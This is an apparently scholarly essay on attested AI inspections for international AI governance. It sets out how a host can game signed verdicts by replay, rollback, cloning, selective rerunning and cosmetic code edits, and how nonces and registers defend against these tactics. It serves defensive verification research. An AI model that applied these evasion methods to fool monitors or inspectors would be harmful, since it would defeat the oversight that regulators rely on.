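# Rollback, replay and selective rerunning of attested verification jobs

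## What an attested verdict proves and what it leaves open

Remote attestation shows a distant party which program a computer is running. A processor that supports attestation loads the program into protected memory, computes a cryptographic hash of it (a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the program changes), and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. Companies that rent cloud servers use attestation to check that the server's owner has not tampered with their software.

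Researchers in AI governance want to use attestation for inspections. An agreed program, often an AI model, would run on the inspected party's machine, examine that party's confidential code, data or models, and issue a signed verdict on whether they satisfy a rule. The signature identifies the program that produced the verdict, but it doesn't show when the program ran or what happened in earlier runs. The machine's owner may present an old verdict (replay), restore the program to an earlier state (rollback), run several copies of it (cloning), or rerun it until it passes and discard the failures (selective rerunning). None of these attacks requires breaking any cryptography.

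Every such inspection has a host, an inspector and a verifier. The host owns the inspected material and controls the machine. The inspector is the agreed program. The verifier wants the verdict and checks the certificate that comes with it. In *RFC 9334*, an Internet Engineering Task Force description of attestation systems, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues divide the verifier's job between a party that appraises the evidence and a "relying party" that acts on the appraisal, though a regulator might well do both.

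### Why put an AI inspector on the host's machine

In an AI audit, the developer does not want to give the auditor its model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and the auditor does not want to give its test questions to a developer who could train the model to pass them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype in which both send encrypted material to protected hardware, which runs the auditor's tests on the model and releases only the score.

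The conflict is sharper between rival states. A government may refuse to limit its own AI development unless it can check that others are limiting theirs, but it will not let a rival's staff browse its models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to run the tests. Hard-coded tests follow steps fixed in advance, so their designers have to foresee whatever the host (called the Prover in the paper) might try. Human auditors can follow up a suspicious finding with a new test, but they see intermediate results that they could carry away. AI auditors can also follow up, and an operator can wipe their memory afterwards. Baker and colleagues were unsure when AI agents would be capable and reliable enough for the job, and they expected logistical and cybersecurity problems in deploying them. They also report a pilot in which the UK AI Security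 Institute used the protected hardware to run confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and the software group OpenMined.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, the other long report of that year, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, discusses at length the problem that human assessors remember the secrets they see. It considers confining these assessors to isolated premises for years, but concedes that such an extreme measure would be unworkable in most cases. A computer that supports confidential computing can hold the host's model and the verifier's secret tests together and release only the result. Harack and colleagues still think a verifier has somewhat more reason to trust a human assessor than a fully automated check, and they suggest calling people in when the automated check finds a problem.

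On confidentiality the case for AI inspectors seems right to me­rely human eyes as well as to governments.

Wiping the memory of AI inspectors between jobs is part of their appeal, but it also removes the safeguard of an inspector who remembers which codebases have already failed. If the host shows a failed codebase to a freshly started AI inspector, it will produce a new verdict with nothing to show that the codebase was inspected before.

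### How the certificate comes about

Suppose an agreement requires developers to pass every request to their most capable models through a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. Baker and colleagues list input filters among the rules such agreements might contain. The verifier wants to know whether a developer's serving code, the software that takes in requests and returns the model's answers, contains a way around the filter. The developer, who is the host, will not show anyone the code but accepts an AI inspector that reads it on the developer's own server and returns one word, pass or fail. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in which a language model in protected hardware searches proprietary code for vulnerabilities and backdoors and produces a score tied to the code's hash.

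The inspector runs in an enclave, a protected environment that the host can start and stop but cannot read or alter. Intel's SGX protects a single process. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine, which is better suited to AI models because the models need a lot of memory.

As the enclave starts, the hardware computes its measurement, a hash of the code and configuration that the host has loaded. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, give the recipe for AMD's version. The processor takes the initial memory page by page and folds each page into a running digest:

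new digest = H(old digest, H(page contents), address, page type, permissions)

H is the hash function SHA-384, and the final digest is the measurement, m. If the host changes one byte or loads the same pages in a different order, m changes. The verifier has its own copy of the agreed inspector, so it can compute the expected m and compare it with the reported value.

The measurement covers only what is in memory at launch, but an AI inspector's model weights are often loaded later because they are so large. Schnabl and colleagues had to load theirs after start-up. The measured start-up code therefore has to hash the inspector's weights itself and reject any that differ from the agreed ones. Otherwise m would identify only the wrapper, and the host could choose the model inside it.

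When the inspector finishes, it requests an attestation report from the hardware. The report contains m and a short data field that the enclave fills as it likes (64 bytes on SEV-SNP), and the hardware key signs the whole. Since 64 bytes will not hold much, the inspector puts a hash there. Let x be the hash of the codebase and v the verdict:

data field = H(x, v)

verdict certificate = signed report containing m and H(x, v), sent along with x and v

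*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) uses the same construction, but its hash also covers the build configuration, the audit settings (such as an AI auditor's prompts) and a digest of any private supporting material.

The verifier then checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, that m belongs to the agreed inspector, and that hashing x and v reproduces the data field. As Russinovich, Fournet and colleagues explain in *Confidential Computing Proofs*, these checks establish only that an enclave started with this code and configuration, and that the code then requested a hardware signature on this message. In the running example, this means that code with measurement m, given input with hash x, returned verdict v.

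An attested verdict prevents the host from swapping in a lenient inspector, turning a fail into a pass, or attaching the pass to another codebase. It does not show that the inspector is any good, because a measurement identifies a program regardless of its quality, and a verdict from an easily fooled inspector still gets a genuine certificate. It also does not show that the host deploys the inspected code. Imamura addresses this by adding a second enclave, which compiles the source and certifies the resulting program. Both problems are serious, but they would arise whether or not the host was honest.

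### Memory that outlives the enclave

An enclave loses its working memory when it stops. To keep data across a restart, the program encrypts it and stores it on the host's disk, which engineers call sealing. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) describes how SGX does this. The sealing key depends on the machine and the enclave's identity, so in the stricter of two modes only the same program on the same machine can open the file. The host cannot read the file or edit it undetected, but it can keep every old version, and the encryption does not show which version is the newest.

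An inspector might well need such memory. Suppose the agreement forgives one minor breach, and the inspector releases only pass or fail to leak as little as possible about the code. The inspector then has to keep its own sealed record of whether the host has used that allowance.

### What the host can and cannot do

The usual threat model treats the host as an adversary. In Asad and colleagues' account of SEV-SNP, the adversary runs the software that manages the virtual machine. It can pause, resume, snapshot and move the machine, and it controls the machine's input and output devices. It can also switch the machine off, which SEV-SNP does not prevent. Such a host controls power, disk, network and scheduling, but it cannot read the enclave's memory, slip old pages into a running enclave without the hardware detecting it, or sign a report itself.

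All of this assumes that the signing key is secure, which may not be true. Imamura cites an attack that extracts such keys with equipment costing under a thousand dollars. The assumption is also riskier in an inspection than in ordinary cloud computing, because SEV-SNP's threat model assumes that whoever physically holds the machine won't attack the chip, and in an inspection that party is the suspect. Harack and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring the hardware or placing it in a neutral country. A host with a stolen key could forge any verdict and would not need replay, rollback, cloning or selective rerunning. Those methods deserve separate study because they work even when every key is safe and every signature is genuine.

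### The four missing statements

Russinovich and colleagues start from a pure function, a computation whose result depends on its input alone. If the inspector were one, the host would gain little by restarting or repeating it, because every run on the same codebase would give the same verdict. AI inspectors differ because they may keep memory and usually choose their words partly at random. Schnabl and colleagues ran the same compressed model through 500 questions from a standard knowledge test on three processor set-ups. It scored 51.4, 52.6 and 48.6 per cent, and they attributed the differences to random sampling. If the pass mark had been 50 per cent, a host could have left out the failing result and reported only a pass.

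A verifier who infers more from the certificate than its one sentence states can go wrong in four ways. First, the verifier may assume that v is recent. But the host can run the inspector on a clean codebase in January, add a bypass in February, and present the January certificate in June. The verifier can detect this if it has a current way to learn the hash of the code in use, because that hash won't match x, but it can't detect it from the certificate alone.

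The verifier may also assume that the inspector loaded its latest saved state, or that only one copy ran. *The Forking Way* (2024) separates these two cases with a small model. An enclave begins in state s₀, and each input i moves it from its current state s to a new state f(s, i), which it seals to disk. In the running example, let i₁ and i₂ be two releases of the serving code, each with one minor breach. If the host is honest, the inspector passes i₁, records the breach in s₁ = f(s₀, i₁), and fails i₂ because it contains the second breach. In a rollback, the host restarts the enclave after the first verdict and supplies the old file s₀ instead of s₁. The inspector then treats the breach in i₂ as the first and passes the release.

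In a cloning attack, the host starts two copies from s₀ and gives i₁ to one and i₂ to the other. Both releases pass again. This time neither copy has read a stale file, since s₀ was the newest state when each started. Both copies have the same measurement m, so the verifier cannot tell from it that there were two.

Finally, an attested verdict leaves open whether other runs gave different verdicts. The host can repeat the inspection of one codebase until it passes by chance, then delete the other results, and the verifier has no way to count the runs. This selective rerunning needs no stored memory. Imamura grants that a favourable verdict does not rule out failed audits.

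The table matches each missing statement to its attack, with the usual starting point for a defence.

| What the certificate does not establish | Attack | What the host does | Where defences start |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict is recent | Replay | Presents an old certificate as new | A nonce: an unpredictable value that the verifier issues once and the inspector includes in the data field |
| The inspector's stored memory was the latest | Rollback | Restarts the inspector with an older sealed file | A monotonic counter: a protected number that can go up but never down |
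| Only one copy ran | Cloning | Runs identical copies and divides the inputs among them | A trusted party outside the host's machine that admits a single copy |
| No other run gave a different verdict | Selective rerunning | Repeats the inspection and shows only the favourable results | A register that accepts exactly one result for each inspection |

A defence against one attack often does not stop another. A host that has received a nonce can still run the inspector ten times on it. Briongos and colleagues found applications that block rollback with a counter but are still vulnerable to cloning.

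## Selective rerunning: how hidden repetition devalues an honest verdict

Suppose the developer in the running example knows its serving code contains a bypass. It loads the code, starts the inspector and gets a fail. It deletes the certificate, restarts the enclave and tries again. On the twelfth attempt the inspector misses the bypass and returns a pass, and the developer sends the passing certificate to the verifier.

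Any host can rerun an inspector selectively, because the host only needs to start and stop a program and delete files. The resulting certificate looks exactly like one from a first attempt, since nothing in it depends on how many runs came before.

Imamura advises verifiers to prescribe the audit settings they require instead of accepting whatever verdicts the developer presents. This stops the developer from trying different prompts and tools until one produces a pass. But the developer can still repeat the prescribed audit, and doing so takes little time. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) used an AI auditor to examine 21 research codebases, and each audit took about 20 to 85 minutes. At that speed, twenty attempts would take between about seven hours and a little over a day.

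### How fast the chance of a pass grows

Let p be the false-pass rate, the probability that code with a violation passes a single run. One run then fails with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which leaves

P(at least one pass in k runs) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

When p is 5 per cent, a violator has a 23 per cent chance of passing at least once in 5 runs, 64 per cent in 20 and 90 per cent in 45. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) applies the same formula to a host that secretly redraws the data sample it must disclose. In one of the paper's examples, five hidden attempts raise the host's chance of escape from 35 to 88 per cent.

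The verifier wants to know how likely it is that a host complies, given that it passed. To work this out, the verifier multiplies its prior odds of compliance by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a compliant host passes divided by the probability that a violator passes. If compliant hosts pass 95 per cent of the time and violators 5 per cent, a single pass has a likelihood ratio of 19. A verifier that started at even odds should now be 95 per cent confident that the host complies.

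If the host may have run the inspector k times and kept the best result, both probabilities change:

likelihood ratio = [1 − 0.05^k] / [1 − 0.95^k]

The numerator is already close to 1 and barely changes as k grows, while the denominator rises towards 1, so the ratio falls.

| Runs the host may have made | Chance that a violator can show a pass | Likelihood ratio of the pass | Confidence in compliance, from even odds |
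|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 19 | 95% |
| 5 | 23% | 4.4 | 82% |
| 10 | 40% | 2.5 | 71% |
| 20 | 64% | 1.6 | 61% |
| 50 | 92% | 1.1 | 52% |

A ratio of 1 would mean that the pass carries no information at all. The inspector is equally accurate in every row.

The possibility of hidden reruns also hurts honest hosts. A compliant developer that ran the inspector once and passed cannot prove that it ran it only once. If the verifier assumes that compliant hosts make one run and that a violator is as likely to have made 20 runs as one, it will expect a violator to produce a pass about 35 per cent of the time. The honest developer's certificate then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.35, or about 2.7. Suspicion alone removes most of the certificate's value as evidence, so compliant hosts have their own reason to want a defence.

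### When the runs are not independent

The formula assumes that every violator has the same false-pass rate. Real violations differ, since some are obvious and others are nearly invisible to a given inspector. Suppose half of violators never pass and the other half pass 10 per cent of the time. The average is still 5 per cent, but 20 runs now succeed in

½ × 0 + ½ × (1 − 0.9^20) ≈ 44%

of cases, not 64 per cent. However many runs the violators make, no more than half of them ever get a pass, so the likelihood ratio never drops below 2.

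In general, for a given average success rate, differences between violators can only lower the share that eventually succeeds, because (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p. Applying the simple formula to the average rate therefore gives the verifier's worst case for that share. An individual violator's chance can still be higher. One in the luckier half has an 88 per cent chance of succeeding within 20 runs, and a host can usually find out which half it is in with a few dozen private attempts.

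False-pass rates do seem to differ this much. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 hidden behaviours in language models and had an AI agent look for them. They trained four versions of a model for each behaviour, and the agent investigated every version 16 times. Using ordinary chat access, it identified the behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but the habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64. If a run that misses the behaviour counts as a pass, the false-pass rates are about 6 and 73 per cent. At those rates, a host with the first behaviour would need 16 attempts on average, while a host with the second would probably pass on its first. (The four versions may differ among themselves, so these are averages too.)

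Some violations need no repetition to pass verification. Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, gave six AI models the source code of four WordPress plugins, each with a known security flaw. For one plugin, none of the models found the flaw in 90 attempts.

Errors can also be correlated within a single run. In *The History Is the Detector*, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) scanned the same version of Pillow, a Python imaging library, ten times with an AI model that judged suspicious lines in small batches. When a verdict changed between runs, other doubtful verdicts in its batch tended to change with it (a correlation of 0.71), while different batches varied independently. This matters because a host with several violations has to get all of them past the inspector in one run. If the inspector misses each of three violations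 20 per cent of the time, independently, it misses all three in fewer than 1 per cent of runs. If all three are in one file and the inspector judges them together, the chance of missing all three could be much closer to 20 per cent.

### What changes from one run to the next

An AI model writes by choosing each fragment of text from a probability distribution, and a random seed determines the choices. Unless the verifier fixes the seed, the inspector gets a new one with each restart.

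What the inspector reads, and in what order, also matters. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two OpenAI models to choose the better of two answers. With one of them, GPT-4o-mini, the answer shown first won most of the trials on 21 of 29 questions. If a codebase is too large to read in full, the inspector also has to choose which files to open, and early choices affect later ones.

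If the inspector works under a time limit, the host can slow the machine down so that the inspector searches less before time runs out. The host can also interrupt a run that seems to be going badly for it. In Rowstron's system, the auditor requests files from the host one at a time, so the host can see which file the auditor is reading and could cut the power when the auditor opens the one with the bypass. That run ends without a verdict, and the host can start another.

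Even the arithmetic can vary between runs, because processors round as they add. The result therefore depends slightly on the order of the additions, which can change with the chip or with the number of requests it handles at once. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) lists this among the likely reasons AI judges change their verdicts, but did not test the causes separately.

### How often AI verdicts change

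The most careful measurements come from AI judges, models that compare or grade other models' output. Researchers usually set a judge's "temperature" to zero so that it always picks the most probable next token and the seed no longer matters. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) used this setting with a fixed version of GPT-4.1 to compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, and ran the comparison three times without changing anything. On average, the outcome (win, loss or tie) differed between two runs on 21.2 per cent of prompts.

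Outcomes changed far more often in close cases. Where a separate run had rated the two answers as equal, 43.4 per cent of outcomes changed on repetition, compared with only about 5 per cent where it had rated one clearly better. Ayyagari reran four judges ten times each, also at temperature zero, and the changes were again uneven. On one benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13 per cent of its verdicts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 5 and 10 per cent. The study's main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed about 5 per cent overall but about 40 per cent on the items where its verdict ever changed. All four judges ran on Google's cloud service, and an inspector on a dedicated machine might give more consistent verdicts.

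Yagubyan left the temperature at its default and repeated each question 50 times. On average, 13.6 per cent of runs disagreed with the majority verdict. Around 30 per cent of the questions got the same verdict every time, but for one question the disagreement rate reached 56 per cent. Some of this variation comes from answer order, which Yagubyan shuffled between runs. *Rating Roulette* (2025) also reports low self-consistency, with newer and larger models doing better.

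Studies of code scanning, which is closer to judging a codebase than choosing between two essays is, give a similar picture. Neef and colleagues ran each combination of model, plugin and prompt three times and counted how often all three runs agreed on whether the known flaw was there. Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs agreed in 95 per cent of cases, Codex GPT-5.4's in 85, Claude Opus 4.6's in 75 and the Qwen models' in 50. Gemini's consistency is less impressive than it looks, because it also had the most flaws that it missed every time.

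In the ten Pillow scans, each run reported between 125 and 147 suspected flaws. Together, the runs reported 243 distinct ones, of which 56 appeared in every run and 55 in only one. Pillow's maintainers later disclosed and fixed five real flaws that had reached the AI stage of the scan. A typical run reported one of these five, and the ten runs combined reported four. Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026), in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, found more consistent results where the flaws were easy to recognise. They ran five configurations of Claude five times each on small JavaScript programs. Of the 158 findings that matched a conventional scanner's results, 134 appeared in all five runs, whereas 80 of the 161 other findings appeared in only one. Snyk sells the conventional scanner, so its use as the basis for comparison calls for some caution, but the difference in repeatability is large.

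Rowstron's experiment comes closest to an attested inspection, although it only emulated the protected hardware. The auditor examined 21 codebases twice, answering the same three questions about the quality of each, and 18 of the 63 answers changed between rounds. One question asked whether the codebase implemented its cryptography correctly. The auditor answered no for 14 codebases in the first round, then yes for four of those in the second. The repetition wasn't clean, because the AI agent asking the questions had the wrong research paper in the second round. Even so, a host that wanted a yes on cryptography would have had good reason to try again.

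These models date from 2024 to the first half of 2026, and newer ones may give more consistent verdicts. But I expect close cases to remain however much models improve, and a host that hides a violation well is deliberately creating one.

### Why a deterministic inspector does not suffice

Fixing the seed and the arithmetic prevents the host from getting a new verdict by rerunning the inspector on an unchanged codebase, but the host supplies the codebase and can change it. If it renames a variable, moves a function or rewords a comment, the inspector reads slightly different text and may reach a different verdict. Twenty harmless edits, each of which the host can make or leave out, give 2^20 versions of the same program, about a million. If the inspector wrongly passes 5 per cent of them, the host should need about twenty tries, as before. It can then deploy the version that passed, so that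 the hash in the certificate matches the code in use.

AI verdicts respond to changes of this kind. When Yagubyan reworded the judges' instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in a quarter of the cases tested. Ayyagari cites work by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which superficial features of the input flipped the verdicts of AI safety evaluators. A host could also learn something from each fail about what the inspector notices, and use it to choose edits more effectively than at random.

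Determinism makes things worse in one respect. The verifier must be able to check what the inspector is, so Imamura requires the auditing program to be open to inspection. The host can therefore get a copy, run it on an ordinary computer outside any enclave, and search for a version that passes. Because the verdict is repeatable, the host then needs only one attested run, and counting attested runs would not expose the search. If the host cannot predict the inspector's random choices, rehearsal still helps it pick a promising version but can't guarantee that the version will pass.

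Banning the resubmission of edited code would be a poor answer, because the inspection is meant to get a developer that fails to remove the bypass and submit corrected code. From the certificates alone, such a correction looks the same as a cosmetic edit, since both show a fail for one hash and a pass for another. The verifier has to know about the earlier fail to ask what changed.

### Scores, and the case of Chatbot Arena

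Some inspections return a number, such as the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses. If scores vary from run to run around a mean μ with standard deviation σ, and follow a normal distribution, the expected best of k independent runs is

E[best of k] = μ + c_k σ, where c_k = k ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)^(k−1) dz

Here φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution. The constant c_k is 0.56 for two runs, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty, so most of the gain comes from the first few runs. The three test scores from Schnabl and colleagues' prototype have a standard deviation of about two percentage points. On that very rough estimate, the best of ten runs would beat the average by about three points.

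An average over many items varies less between runs than a single verdict does. Yorke's judge changed a fifth of its individual outcomes, but its total score moved by only about a point. Between the first two runs, the outcomes for 56 prompts shifted towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the changes mostly cancelled out. A host far below the pass mark therefore gains little by rerunning a long test, but a host just below it may need only a few attempts to pass.

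The best-documented case of private repetition involves scores on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbot answers and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a ranking. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let certain companies test several unreleased models in private and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google between January and March 2025. Visitors cast real votes on every variant, but the ranking was distorted because these companies could leave out their lower scores.

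To measure the effect, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with error margins of about 20 points each, and four other models ranked between them. The 17-point gap is well within noise, but a company that can publish the higher score can rank higher by chance. If the margins are 95 per cent intervals, σ is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would on average score some 22 points too high.

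Companies usually submit variants that really differ, which can make the gain larger. Two versions of another model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the gain, about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. The researchers acknowledge that several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They had no access to the scores of Meta's unpublished variants, so their data can't show how much Meta gained.

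Choosing among different models is also partly legitimate, because the winner may really be better. In this respect, the Arena case is more like a host that edits its codebase between runs than one that repeats the same run. Either way, the published score is inflated, because it is the highest of several noisy scores and readers take it for a single measurement.

### Repetition in the open

Singh and colleagues' first recommendation is that the site publish every result permanently. They do not ask it to stop repeated testing, which improves the verdict if the verifier sees all k results.

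In the earlier example, each pass multiplies the odds of compliance by 19 and each fail divides them by 19. If runs are independent, a complete record of s passes and f fails has a likelihood ratio of 19^(s − f). If a violator fails four times, then passes and shows only the pass, a verifier who suspects up to five runs still gets a likelihood ratio of 4.4 to 1 in favour of compliance. The full record would give a ratio of almost 6,900 to 1 against compliance.

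Full disclosure removes even the advantage of choosing when to stop. A violator with a 5 per cent false-pass rate that repeats the inspection openly has a 1 in 19 chance of ever having more passes than fails. If it repeats the inspection in secret, its chance of getting a pass to show approaches certainty as the repeats continue.

An agreement could also fix the number of runs at five in advance and accept the majority verdict. Compliant hosts would then pass 99.9 per cent of the time and violators about 0.1 per cent, giving a likelihood ratio of roughly 860. With the same inspector and number of runs, the ratio was 4.4 when the host could pick the result.

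Experiments support the principle, if not the exact figures. In Yagubyan's data, a majority of 11 runs matched the majority of all 50 about 95 per cent of the time. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro graded 20 solutions to a spacecraft-routing problem five times each. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the reliability of a single grade was r = 0.748 and that of the five-run average was 0.937, as the standard formula kr / (1 + (k − 1)r) predicts for k runs. Pooling also helps with searches. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an exercise in which an AI agent had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately altered model. A single agent succeeded 13 per cent of the time, and many agents pooling their findings succeeded 42 per cent.

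Repetition cannot correct a mistake that the inspector makes every time. In the Snyk tests, all 25 Claude runs on one program reported a database vulnerability in a harmless function that only printed text and returned an empty list. False passes can be just as consistent, as the undetected WordPress flaw shows. If one violator in a hundred has a violation that the inspector never notices, the likelihood ratio of a pass cannot exceed 100, however many times the host runs the inspection.

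## Replay and freshness: what a nonce does and does not show

Replay doesn't require rerunning the job or getting a lucky result. The developer's January certificate still passes every check in June, and the host can also show one verifier a certificate that it obtained for another.

To detect replay, the verifier has to establish that a certificate is fresh, meaning that it still describes the host's situation. In RFC 9334, Birkholz and colleagues treat this as a question of age. The verifier estimates when the enclave produced its evidence and rejects anything older than a limit it chooses. Some gap always remains, because the host can add a bypass a minute after the inspector signs. A looser limit is sometimes better because it lets the parties reuse evidence that takes a lot of work to produce, such as the result of an hour-long AI inspection.

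### Three ways to date a certificate

The most obvious method is a timestamp. The enclave reads a clock when it signs and includes the time in the signed data. The verifier subtracts that time from its own and accepts the certificate if the difference is below the limit, with some allowance for disagreement between the clocks. The verifier doesn't need to keep a record of individual inspections. But the host must not be able to control the clock, and Birkholz and colleagues note that many protected environments have no clock of their own. If the enclave gets the time from the host's machine, the host can set the date to June in January, run the inspector on clean code, and save the certificate to use in June, when it will look fresh.

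A nonce removes the need for a clock in the enclave. The verifier draws an unpredictable number, notes the time, and sends the number to the host, who passes it to the enclave. The enclave includes it in the data it signs. When a certificate comes back with the right nonce, the verifier knows that the enclave signed it after the nonce existed, and two readings of the verifier's own clock give the greatest possible age of the signature. This costs an extra exchange of messages and a record of every unanswered nonce. (If the enclave has a trustworthy clock that merely disagrees with the verifier's, a single nonce exchange can measure the difference, and timestamps suffice from then on.)

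In the third method, a distributor sends a new epoch identifier to all hosts and verifiers, say every hour, and each enclave's certificate includes the latest identifier the enclave has received. Because messages take time to arrive, the verifier accepts the current identifier and perhaps the previous one. If it accepts both and identifiers change hourly, a certificate stays acceptable for one to two hours after the enclave makes it.

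| Method | Who issues what | What the verifier has to remember | How long a certificate stays acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | The enclave adds the time from a trusted clock | Only its age limit | Until its age exceeds the limit |
| Nonces | The verifier sends a new number for each inspection | Every unanswered nonce and its time of issue | Until the nonce expires or the verifier has accepted an answer to it |
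| Epoch identifiers | A distributor sends everyone the same value at intervals | A short list of recent identifiers | Until its identifier drops off the list |

Epoch identifiers suit large fleets of devices, but they give a host more opportunity to cheat. In *Epoch Markers*, a draft standard for such identifiers, Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues (2026) warn that a machine can produce evidence while it is in a good state and release it later in the same epoch. Shorter epochs limit this but lead verifiers to reject evidence from honest machines with slow connections. An attacker who can delay the identifiers on their way to a verifier can also get it to accept evidence from a past epoch. In inspections, a host that receives every identifier automatically can start as many runs as it likes without contacting the verifier. Where each session has to be unique, the draft's remedy is to add a nonce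 from the verifier.

Remembering nonces is a burden for a public service. *Requesting a Freshness Nonce for Attestation Evidence in Certificate Signing Requests* (Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues, 2026) describes how a device gets a nonce from a certificate authority before asking it to certify a key. It warns that attackers could exhaust the authority's memory with requests that never lead to evidence, and advises short lifetimes and a cap on open nonces. The *Epoch Markers* draft offers a way to avoid storing nonces. The verifier's servers share a secret key and issue a time with an authentication tag, so any server can later recognise the value as genuine.

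A verifier of AI developers deals with few hosts, so it can easily keep the record. It should do so because a verifier that stores nothing cannot detect when a host answers the same challenge twice.

### The exchange, step by step

In the running example, a nonce exchange could go as follows.

1. The verifier opens job j, the June inspection of the serving code. It draws a 256-bit nonce n and records j, n, the time and a deadline.
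2. The host starts the inspector and passes it j and n.
3. The inspector generates a signing key pair inside the enclave, with public key pk. Only then does it read the codebase and compute the hash x.
4. The inspector examines the codebase and reaches verdict v.
5. It requests an attestation report with this data field:

   data field = H(j, n, x, v, pk)

6. The host sends the verifier the report together with j, n, x, v and pk.
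7. The verifier checks the signature, the measurement and the hash as before. It then looks up n, confirms that n belongs to j and that the deadline has not passed, and crosses n off.

The single hash prevents the host from combining parts of different inspections. If the hash omitted x or v, the host could attach the nonce to another codebase or another verdict. If it omitted j, a host with two open inspections might answer one with the other's certificate, unless the verifier's own records link each nonce to one job. Tschofenig and colleagues need such a link because their certificate authority cannot see which nonce the evidence contains. They recommend sending the nonce request and the later certificate request in the same transaction. They also require the nonce to be part of the evidence, because otherwise the host could put a new nonce next to an old signed report.

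The public key pk matters if the inspector signs anything besides the verdict, such as a list of findings, or if the verifier wants to send the inspector secret test questions. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) describes a comparable arrangement for parties who distrust each other. A program in the protected virtual machine generates a key and uses it to sign the agreed list of software components. The attestation report ties that key to the measurement, and each party that connects supplies its own nonce.

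A separate relying party that acts on the verifier's appraisal faces the same problem, because the host could show it an old appraisal. In one of the RFC's examples, the relying party therefore issues a second nonce. The verifier can also give its appraisal an expiry date.

### When the nonce arrives too late

An inspector might include the nonce n only in the report that introduces its public key pk, as H(n, pk), and sign its verdicts separately with the matching private key. Suppose such an inspector has been running since January, when it passed a clean codebase. In June the verifier sends n, the enclave returns a new report containing H(n, pk), and the host attaches the January verdict. The signature on the verdict is valid under pk, but the verdict is five months old. Even if the enclave produces this report only once, at start-up, the host can collect verdicts while the enclave runs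 and present whichever suits it.

Including the verdict in the report does not show that the verdict is recent if the inspector adds the nonce at the last moment. The host could let the inspector finish its work in January, pause the enclave just before it requests a nonce, and resume it in June. An earlier version of the certificate draft, *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols* (Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues, 2026), illustrates the general point with a device's start-up software. The device must sign again for each new nonce, but the measurement it signs changes only when someone updates that software.

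Birkholz and colleagues suggest that the enclave could report how long it has held a value before signing it. Applied to a verdict, their calculation is

greatest age = (time of appraisal − time the verifier sent n) + (time of signing − time of verdict)

The verifier's clock measures the first difference, and the enclave's clock measures the second. A host that controls the enclave's clock can make the second arbitrarily small.

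The exchange above avoids the problem because the inspector opens the codebase only after it receives a nonce. The inspector should also discard the nonce after one verdict. The certificate does not record the order of these steps, but the measurement identifies the program, and the verifier can read the program's source to see when it receives n.

### Who picks the nonce

If the host picks the nonce, it can run the inspector in January with a number of its own and announce that number in June. The verifier can check that it has never seen the number before, which exposes a certificate used twice, but it cannot tell that the certificate is recent. (In Rowstron's prototype, the session nonce comes from the host.)

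Predictable nonces from the verifier fail in the same way. If they run 1, 2, 3, the host can prepare an answer to number 57 long before the verifier sends it. Tschofenig and colleagues therefore require at least 64 bits of entropy and forbid reuse. That is ample for inspections, because the host would have to complete a whole inspection for every guess. Even if the host prepared a million certificates in advance, the chance that one of them matched the verifier's nonce would be about 1 in 18 trillion.

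Recent proposals for signed AI outputs differ on whether a nonce is necessary. In *AEX* (Guan, 2026), the provider of a language model signs a statement that links a customer's request to the response. The customer may add a nonce, which is then included in the hash of the request. Guan keeps the nonce optional so that existing software still works, but urges its use where privacy or freshness matters. Without it, identical requests have identical hashes, so an old signed response also matches a new request. This may not matter to a customer who rarely repeats a request, but an inspection programme repeats its requests by design. If the host still claims to run codebase x, the June request is identical to the January one. The IETF draft also makes the nonce optional by letting an authority that needs no proof of freshness return an empty one. An inspector should treat an empty nonce as an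 error and stop.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) gives customers a cryptographic proof that a response came from the model the provider advertised. The customer picks a nonce of at least 128 bits for each request, so the provider cannot return an old response with its old proof. The provider draws a second nonce, of 256 bits, for each attempt. This second nonce varies the model's random choices, so a customer cannot probe the model's internal scores by repeating a nonce. A counter would also have made the attempts distinct, but customers could have used it to learn how many requests other people were making.

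### One nonce, many runs

From the exchange above, the verifier can conclude that the inspector examined x after the verifier issued n and before the certificate arrived. Nobody could have known n earlier, because it was unpredictable. If the hash function and the hardware key are secure, nobody can make a valid report containing a hash of n without having n. The agreed inspector also takes in n before it opens the codebase, so the inspection must have followed the issue of n.

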